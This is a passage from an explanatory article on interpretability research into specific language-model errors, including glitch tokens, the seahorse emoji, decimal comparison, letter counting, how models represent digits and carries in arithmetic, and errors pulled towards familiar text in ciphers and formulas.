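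The explanation also predicted failures in models whose weights are private. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared much of their vocabulary with some open models, so Land and Bartolo tried the tokens that had failed in those models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they used only the vocabulary to guess which tokens would fail, choosing long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these tokens did fail. None caused failures in Claude 3, which appears to have a different vocabulary.

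A further prediction is that a model should do better if it receives the same string as a sequence of well-trained tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this on ten open models in *GlitchPatch* and repaired 85% of glitch tokens. For example, one model described "fortawesome", an icon library, as a game about building forts until they split the token differently.

This support is weaker than it looks because Tang and colleagues counted any token that a model could not repeat, spell or count the characters of. Such tokens made up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1%. Tang and colleagues also searched for the split that worked best for each token. In the three models where they instead broke each token into the pieces it was built from, they repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens. Lack of training on the token is therefore unlikely to explain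 all the failures in this larger group.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) reasoned in the other direction, from embeddings to training text. Finke used the lengths of embeddings in GPT-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released, to argue that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that many other things affect an embedding's length. For example, Land and Bartolo had found that length did not reveal unused embeddings in the first version of OLMo, because training did not shrink them.

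### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, people noticed that asking ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, could set off a long series of wrong emojis, apologies and new attempts. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who suggested that models may have picked up the mistake from the many people who believe the emoji exists, or generalised from the many other sea animals that have emojis.

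A false belief would explain one wrong answer, but not the series of attempts. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation based on how a model chooses its next token:

1. The model starts to answer that the emoji exists, so an emoji should come next.
2. Its layers build up an internal state that roughly combines "seahorse" with "emoji", just as they would combine "fish" with "emoji" before writing a fish.
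3. The last step compares this state with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the state is $h$ and a token's output embedding is $w_t$, the token's score is $h \cdot w_t$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.
4. No token or sequence of tokens stands for a seahorse emoji, so the best match is something nearby, such as a horse or a tropical fish.
5. The model reads its own output as it continues. The emoji is visibly wrong, so the model tries again and runs into the same problem.

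Vogel looked for the second step with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the state at an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest there. In the middle layers of a Llama model, it showed "sea" and "horse" at the position where the emoji should appear. This observation makes the explanation more credible but doesn't establish the cause. An intervention could test that by removing the "seahorse" part of the state and checking whether the model then wrote an unrelated emoji.

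The explanation also predicts similar trouble with any other nonexistent emoji that many people believe is real, but no trouble when a model has learned that the emoji doesn't exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI simply answered that there was no such emoji, which fits the second prediction. Both also had information about the blog post describing the problem. They may have learned the answer from coverage of ChatGPT's mistake, in which case they could still fail on a less famous emoji.

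### "9.11 is larger than 9.9"

Many models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or, in the most studied version, 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined this error in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its tool finds the neurons (single units in the feed-forward networks) that contribute most to an answer and describes the kind of text that activates each one. When Llama answered wrongly, the active neurons included some associated with dates, including that of the September 11 attacks, and others associated with Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so the model may have been using an ordering that is correct for verses and dates but not for decimals. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, Llama answered correctly.

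The result shows that the neurons contributed to the error. It is weaker evidence that Llama was treating the numbers as dates or verses, because a neuron may respond to several things and its description may capture only one. The question also has only two likely answers, so any change that makes the model less likely to give the wrong one can appear to fix the error.

A very different intervention also repaired the error in the same model. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama always gave the wrong answer when the prompt used "Q:" and "A:", but always gave the right one when the question was followed by just "Answer:". Sandoval corrected the answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful prompt into the failing one. Copying in the other direction caused the error. Repairing the error the same way in layer 9 or layer 11 did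 not work.

Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but sampling randomness was turned off, so these are close to one trial repeated 1,000 times. The results on other numbers are more informative. Only two of the five pairs Sandoval tried produced the error in the question-and-answer layout, and the repair failed on one of them, 10.9 against 10.11. Sandoval also found that any eight even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while odd-numbered heads never worked. This finding needs replication, because the numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary and it is hard to see why training would divide them this way.

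The explanation based on dates and verses also fits Sandoval's pairs poorly. Llama correctly judged 8.7 to be larger than 8.12 in both layouts, although August 12 comes after August 7 and verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7. Perhaps the association with September 11 is unusually strong, but that would not explain the error on 10.11. Both explanations may describe part of what happens with 9.8 and 9.11, but neither predicts which other pairs will fail. Many more kinds of error support the broader proposal that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as quantities.

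### The letters in "strawberry"

In a comment on *Introducing Transluce a letter from the founders*, a reader described using Transluce's tool to investigate why Llama had answered that there were no "rs" in "berry". The active neurons included some related to currency and Indian cities, and "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The association with rupees may well have caused the error for that particular wording, but models also got the count wrong when people asked about "the letter r", which has nothing to do with rupees.

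The usual explanation for letter-counting errors is tokenisation. According to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), GPT-4o reads "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "raw" and "berry". The model receives an embedding for each token rather than the letters in it. If tokenisation is the cause, models should have trouble with ordinary words in general, and GPT-4o did often fail when asked to count the letter "r" in 7,790 English words. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested several models on four letter-counting tasks, such as finding the number of different letters in a word, and all of them struggled.

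*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) concludes that models cannot reason about the word "strawberry" because they receive only numbers, but a workaround it gives shows that this is too strong. ChatGPT could list the word's letters in order and then correctly count three "r"s in its own list. So it had learned how the tokens were spelled, even though its input did not contain the letters, and writing them out made each one available for it to read.

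Tokenisation therefore explains why a model has to recall a word's spelling, while a person can read it off the page. It doesn't explain why a model that can recall the spelling still miscounts the letters when it answers straight away. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word and that models did equally badly on common and rare words, and it concluded that the main problem is counting.

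The concentration of errors on repeated letters doesn't establish this, because the paper lists several possible causes. The model may have learned that "berry" contains an "r" but not that it contains two. It may have learned the letters in each token but fail to add them up. Or it may tend to answer zero or one because those are the right answers for most letters in most words. The successful workaround is evidence against the first cause for "strawberry", but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

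Tokenisation implies that models will have trouble with letters, but it doesn't predict which words they will get wrong. The explanation of glitch tokens is more precise, because Land and Bartolo could use it to list particular strings in advance, and many of those strings did fail.

### Which of these errors remain

A famous error often disappears while its cause remains. ChatGPT stopped giving strange answers to the original glitch tokens within weeks of their discovery, but Rumbelow and Watkins could still get such answers from the underlying GPT-3 models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models now count the "r"s in "strawberry" correctly, and presents evidence that developers trained some of them on that question. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got some small variations wrong. Gemini, for example, miscounted when "strawberry"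 had an extra "r" and a distracting parenthesis.

Glitch tokens also persist in recent open models. Tang and colleagues, using a broad definition, found them in Google's Gemma 4 and in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with its written reasoning turned off. They asked five of the models they tested for an exact copy of text containing a glitch token, and the models succeeded only 39.5% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, citing the post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. In that post, users found that "see the below" followed by a dash could make Claude write an imaginary user's message or a whole invented conversation. A poorly trained token is an unlikely cause, though, because these ordinary words must have appeared many times in Claude's training data. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that Claude was continuing the prompt as if it were an unfinished document,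 which would explain why adding "math proof" or "story" to the phrase made it write one.

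## Arithmetic errors and how models hold numbers

Researchers can learn more from a wrong sum than from a wrong comparison of 9.11 and 9.9, because the comparison can be wrong in only one way, while the sum can be off by different amounts. They can give a model thousands of sums, count how often it is off by 1, 10 or 100, and consider what method of calculation would produce those errors. They have also worked out how some small networks add, so they can predict those networks' errors from the method and check whether they occur.

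### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to do it on a "clock" with 59 hours. In the trained networks, the numbers lay on circles, with the number $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. Each step from one number to the next was therefore a turn through the same angle.

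In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers $a$ and $b$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right answer gets the highest score, because cosine is largest at zero. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, since $\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$, and attention heads can do that. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not respond to the input, training produced a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. This network takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

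$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb\big) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The large brackets on the right contain a point on the circle that depends only on $a+b$, which is what the network needs. The factor in front depends only on $a-b$ and, ignoring its sign, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The rest of the network doubles the angle but keeps this distance, so the score is

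$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the right answer, the last factor is 1 in both formulas, so the clock score is 1 for every sum. The pizza score falls from 1 when the two numbers are the same to 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so a pizza network with one circle cannot distinguish them. Its weak answers should cluster on pairs with a particular difference, whatever their sum.

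Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the scores of the pizza network, which has fixed attention, but not in the scores of the clock network, which has ordinary attention. The weakness matters much less in a complete network, which uses several circles with different values of $k$, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the next. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers, while with three circles it got 91.4% right. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

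The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the one-circle pizza network's scores, but the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still accounted for 75%. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism if nobody has tested a rival formula. The clock formula was also incomplete for the clock network, whose one-circle scores varied with the sum $a+b$. Zhong and colleagues could only guess that the network's last step was imprecise.

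Whether these are two mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level and differ only in low-level details. The pattern of weak answers reveals those details.

### Carries that start too far away

Ordinary addition has carries, which are awkward for a model that writes from left to right. It has to write the first digit of the answer before the last, but a carry from the last column can change the first digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a one-layer network trained on five-digit sums deals with this. It calculates each digit of the answer separately, using three columns:

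1. It adds the two digits in the current column and drops any ten.
2. It checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry, or sums to exactly 9 and so would pass one on.
3. If that column sums to 9, it checks whether the column after it produces a carry.

Each of the network's three attention heads handles one column. Quirke and Barez ablated the heads one at a time and measured the loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. For sums without carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they removed the head for the current column, but only to 0.08 when they removed either of the others.

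This method gets 45 + 55 right. The tens column sums to 9 and the units column produces a carry, so the network puts a 1 in the hundreds place. But in 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9 before it reaches the thousands place. The network calculates the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens columns. Both sum to 9 and neither produces a carry by itself, so Quirke and Barez's written version of the algorithm gives 0 instead of 1. They report that their analysis predicted high loss on such sums and that experiments confirmed it, even though they had added extra examples of this kind to the training data.

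This limit comes from the network's method, so other networks that write from left to right don't necessarily share it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes how a model can handle long chains of carries. The model sorts the columns into those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't and those that might, and resolves the uncertain ones by the time it reaches the equals sign. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that two-layer networks add the digits in their first layer and handle the carries in their second, and reported suggestive evidence of the same procedure in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

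### Errors that change one digit

Researchers did not know in advance how a general-purpose language model adds, so they had to infer the method from its errors. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first predicted how a model would err if it stored each number as a single, slightly inexact quantity. When it added several numbers, its errors should form a bell curve around the right answer. For example, the sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833, so the model should answer 834 more often than 823, and should hardly ever answer 633.

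They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. In the example above, 633 and 823 are more likely mistakes than 831 or 834.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. A model that compared inexact quantities would be wrong most often when the units differed and very rarely when the hundreds did.

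Llama got about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are around $10^{14}$ such sums, so it could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4o made too few errors on short sums to analyse, but when Levy and Geva gave it 15 numbers to add, most of its errors were also multiples of 10.

These results suggested that models store a number as separate decimal digits. Llama's input does not force it to do so, because its vocabulary has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, and nothing in the token for 375 marks it as a 3, a 7 and a 5. Levy and Geva therefore trained probes to look for the digits inside the model. For a digit $x_i$ in base $b$, the probe is the matrix $P$ that minimises

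$$\sum \big\lVert P h - \text{circle}_b(x_i) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \text{circle}_b(t) = \big(\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\big)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at the number and the sum runs over the training examples. $P$ turns the long list of numbers in $h$ into a point on a plane, as close as possible to the place where the digit belongs on a circle. In base 10 the digits are 36 degrees apart, so a 3 belongs at 108 degrees. If the probe gives a point at 104 degrees, the researcher reads it as a 3. Each digit position has its own probe.

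The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the base-10 probes read every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, a model that receives each digit as a separate token. A probe for the whole value, read from one circle, was correct less than 1% of the time.

That last comparison is not quite fair, because with 2,000 numbers on one circle the angle has to be right to within a tenth of a degree, whereas a decimal digit allows an error of up to 18 degrees. Bases such as 9 and 11 make a better comparison because they need about the same precision as base 10. In most bases other than 10, the probes read no more than about 20% of numbers correctly, so the result still favours base 10.

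To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed its internal state along the two directions a probe had found. This moves a digit halfway round its circle, which adds or subtracts 5, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half of cases it came close, for example with the flipped digit off by one.

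This is much better than the under 1% they got when they treated the number as a quantity on a line and tried to move it to a chosen value. But if the model used only the digit circles, the flip should have worked nearly every time. Levy and Geva suggest that Llama may also store the number in another form, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3, where they intervened. The intervention was also crude, because they magnified the flipped part of the state by a factor of 19, about as far as they could go before the model stopped answering with a number.

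### Other calculations that would make the same errors

Several other mechanisms could make a model wrong by exactly 10 or 100. The simplest is a carrying error. In Levy and Geva's example, the units add up to 23, so the model should carry 2 to the tens column. If it carries 1, it gets 823 without misreading any digit. A carrying error usually changes a digit by one, so it explains 823 much better than 633.

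In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method of calculation. In Llama 3 8B and three other models, they found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and another because 226 is even. Each neuron makes some answers a little more likely, and the right answer, 158, gets the most combined support. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the model's performance, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a pattern they had defined.

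The neurons contribute to the answers. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and less on other problems. They also compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more of these neurons associated with them, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

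This comparison shows why the model missed the right answer, but not which wrong answer it would give instead. In a bag of heuristics, the strongest wrong answer should be the one that fits most of the same patterns as the right answer. If the neurons for last digits are reliable and those for ranges are vague, 158 will become 168 or 148. If it's the other way round, it will become 157 or 159. The proposal can therefore explain the errors Levy and Geva reported, but it could also have explained errors that formed a bell curve around the right answer.

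A more exact rival comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they could describe the internal state for a number $a$ by combining a straight line with four circles:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

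As $a$ increases, the state goes round each circle once every $T$ numbers and also moves along the line, so it traces a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating one number's helix by an amount that depends on the other number, much like the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, an older open model, attention heads move the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

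Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting the state for the right one. The real state raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 points. A state rebuilt from the helix formula raised it by 7.21 points, and one rebuilt from a smooth polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses, although they could not find the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

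A model that represents numbers as a helix should make much the same errors as one that represents each digit separately. The table shows how far a wrong answer would be from the right one on each circle of the helix.

| Size of error | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |
| 100 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the correct answer on three of the four circles, while one that is off by 1 matches it on none. An answer that is off by 100 matches on all four and differs only on the straight line. So if the helix is a little inaccurate, the model should often be wrong by exactly 10 or 100. This comparison is rough, because the circles with longer periods are also larger, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study sums as large as Levy and Geva's.

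In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), they found one pathway that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. For 47 + 28, the first might put the answer in the seventies while the second gives 5 as the last digit. When asked how it adds, however, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It was presumably trained on many explanations of that method, so its description reflects how people explain addition and is a poor guide to how it calculates.

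If the rough estimate is off by too much, a model like this should be wrong by a multiple of 10. An error of 100 should be about as likely as one of 90 or 110, so a cluster of errors at exactly 100 would favour a separate hundreds digit or a helix.

A more selective test would use sums whose correct answer has a 0 in the tens place, such as 803. A model that stored the total approximately might answer 793, which is close in value but changes two digits. If the model stored the tens digit on its own circle, where 0 is next to 9, it might answer 893. Levy and Geva's figures do not separate these cases, because adding or subtracting 10 usually changes only one digit.

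### Swapping one digit's calculation

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the models calculate each digit of a sum separately. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, such as neurons that responded similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran the model on one sum and replaced the activity of one column's neurons with their activity from a different sum. If the model calculates each digit separately, running it on 347 + 231 (578) with the units neurons' activity from 261 + 512 (773) should produce 573.

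The swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The tens result is the most informative because a model with only a last-digit pathway and a rough estimate of the total should have no neurons that change the tens without changing the hundreds. The tens swap worked in 54% of cases in OLMo 2 7B, but in only 15% in the larger Llama 3 70B. Claude 3.5 Haiku may still work as Lindsey and colleagues describe, since different models may have learned different methods.

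The experiment has two weaknesses. Baeumel and colleagues reported each column's results for whichever definition of its group of neurons worked best, and the groups were large, together covering about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B. Their main tests also used sums without carries. When they swapped in units neurons from a sum with a carry, the units digit changed but the tens digit mostly did not go up by one. The model therefore seems to handle carries elsewhere, so a model could make carrying errors even when it adds each column correctly.

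Baeumel and colleagues also looked at individual neurons and found many of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described as a bag of heuristics. A neuron that responded to results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to the units group. These seemingly unrelated heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation, although Baeumel and colleagues examined only a small sample and call the evidence preliminary.

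*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on whether models store the whole value. Using a probe designed for wave-like patterns, Kadlčík and colleagues read exact values from the input embeddings of several open models almost perfectly. Levy and Geva's failure to read whole values was therefore partly due to their probe. The result doesn't rule out separate digits, because the digits together determine the value, and both digit circles and a helix would contain such waves. Kadlčík and colleagues also found that the precision of the embeddings explained much of the models' error in simple arithmetic, and that bringing the embeddings closer to the ideal pattern reduced the errors. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, also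 reduced errors by strengthening the waves.

A model may store digits well but still add them poorly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. Just before the answer, probes could recover the last digit of each of the two numbers but almost no trace of the last digit of the sum.

### Carrying errors in larger models

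If carrying has its own mechanism, it should produce its own errors. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead to predict a carry. The first digit of 147 + 293 depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. Looking one column ahead is enough here, because 4 + 9 exceeds 9 whatever happens in the units. In 147 + 255, however, the tens digits add up to exactly 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only at the tens has to guess.

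They tested this with five sets of 100 sums. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B both had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether there was a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142. If the models only had difficulty with carries, 256 + 142 would have been easy, so this result is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. Probing also supported it. When the models were about to write the first digit, the probes read the last digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy.

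Baeumel and colleagues also claim that the models' overall accuracy matches the prediction almost exactly, but that evidence is weaker. They count 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, and assume that the model guesses only when the sum is 9. This gives

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%$$

for the first digit, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% that they measured. But the 19 sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guesses on those should get about 95% right. Three of the four measured accuracies are between 97% and 98%, which suggests that the models do somewhat better than guess and may have some information about the units.

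The same limit seems to affect Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at once. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it has to answer in two tokens. It was much less accurate on the last digit of the first token when a carry had to come from two columns to the right. When the answer fits in one token, as in Levy and Geva's sums, Llama has to work out all the digits together, so this experiment doesn't show that missed carries caused the errors there.

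*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the leading models of 2025 on 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, asking for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time. The size of the shift fits the way each model divides numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models, which take one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes,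 and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token. Tokenisation influences the form of these errors but isn't enough to explain why they happen, since the models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall.

In the other kind, which the researchers call a close carry error, the model carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when it totals 10. These errors look like independent slips, which could also explain some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. To check, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first error. The counts roughly matched what independent slips would produce, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry. Running the same sums again would show more directly whether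 the errors are slips or particular sums always go wrong.

Close carry errors seem to support the one-column lookahead, but they include two different cases. In 11 + 19, the units sum to 10, so a model that looks one column ahead has all the information it needs. A model that relies on a rough estimate could still go wrong, because 10 is only just enough for a carry. Bie and colleagues would count the answer 29 as a close carry error, along with errors where the digits sum to 9 and the model has to look further ahead. Counting the two cases separately would help to decide between lookahead and rough estimation, even for models whose weights are private.

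### What the errors showed before anyone looked inside

Levy and Geva's error counts were enough to rule out a model that answers by adding inexact quantities and reading off the total. They also pointed to a base-10 representation before the researchers trained any probes. The probes could have contradicted this by working better in another base or by failing in every base.

The counts could not show where in the model the digits mattered. A model might calculate with quantities and then confuse the token for 833 with the token for 823 as it writes the answer. The comparison task makes this less likely, because the model only had to choose between two numbers in the question, but it might have confused the tokens as it read them. The first probes did not settle the matter either, because Levy and Geva read and altered the digits of numbers that the model had been given, and intervened only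 on sums that added zero. A later experiment that swapped neurons between sums showed that Llama also handles the digits separately while it works out the answer.

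## Errors pulled towards familiar text

The way a model stores digits can't explain every arithmetic error. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32. When asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common on the web, while the second has no particular use. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested both formulas on many numbers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), and GPT-4 got 33% right with the first and none with the second. They had predicted this difference from how developers train language models.

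### From training to predicted errors

Biologists often reason in this way. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so it ought to have a good memory for places. It does in fact beat the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on hidden food, at tests of spatial memory. McCoy and colleagues asked what problem a language model has had to solve, and answered that it has mostly had to predict the next word of internet text. They left aside the shorter stage of training that comes afterwards. From this they made three predictions:

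- A model should do better at a common task than at a rare one of equal difficulty, because it has seen more examples.
- It should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.
- It should sometimes do better when the input is likely text, but this effect should be weaker and less regular.

The second prediction is the least obvious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model should give to an output is

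$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input. The second, called the prior, is how likely the output is as text, whatever the input. With a simple cipher, only one message fits each input, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a first factor of zero, and the prior would make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several messages a first factor above zero, so the prior can affect which one it outputs.

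The likelihood of the input should matter mainly when a model needs to have seen that particular input before. For example, it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Seven involved rearranging or respelling text: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, acronyms, sorting, reversing word order, and swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it. The others were counting, multiplication, the two formulas, and birthdays. They chose tasks that the models would often fail, so the results show which cases are harder but not how often models fail in ordinary use.

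For the second prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with others of the same length. They then shuffled those words to make a very unlikely version. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Factor | Task | More familiar case | Less familiar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
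| Task | Forming acronyms | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Output | Decoding a cipher | Likely sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Output | Reversing word order | Likely sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Input | Encoding a cipher | Likely sentence: 21% | Shuffled words: 11% |
| Input | Giving birthdays | Famous people: 99% | Obscure people: 23% |

Even accuracy at counting depended on how common the answer was. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list contained 30 letters but only 17% of the time when it contained 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

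GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. This helps to rule out the explanation that reverse order is just harder than forward order. The cipher in the table moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and encoded only 21% of them. This is good evidence for the prediction that the likelihood of the output matters more than that of the input.

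Other results fit this pattern less well. A shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common in web text because people use it to hide spoilers, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the web text they counted may differ from GPT-4's training text, which is private. Some errors also went towards less common words. In a message with a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", probably because the instructions were about ciphers. The errors therefore went towards text that was likely given the whole prompt, including parts that should not have affected the answer.

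### How "owl" became "own"

McCoy and colleagues also tried to predict particular wrong answers. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy", while "own" would become "bja". GPT-4 decoded every word correctly except the last, which it gave as "own".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the model is 98% sure that "y" stands for "l" and gives only a 0.1% chance to "n". Suppose also that "own" is 5,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Then

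$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid \text{bjy})}{P(\text{owl} \mid \text{bjy})} = \frac{0.001}{0.98} \times 5000 \approx 5$$

The model favours "own" by about five to one, although it has learned the cipher well. In other sentences, "monument" became "moment" and "otters" became "others".

Almost any word would be more likely than "owl" in that sentence, so a wrong answer that is more likely than the right one is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from the particular wrong word that McCoy and colleagues had in mind for each sentence. Both models wrote that word more often than the right one, and random mistakes in single letters would rarely have produced it.

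When a model knows a cipher less well, its prior towards familiar text should have more influence on its answers. GPT-4's answers for a shift of 10, which is rare, had almost nothing to do with the message. Correcting them took an average of 68 single-letter changes, compared with about three for rot-13. Many were famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### Separating memory, likelihood and noisy steps

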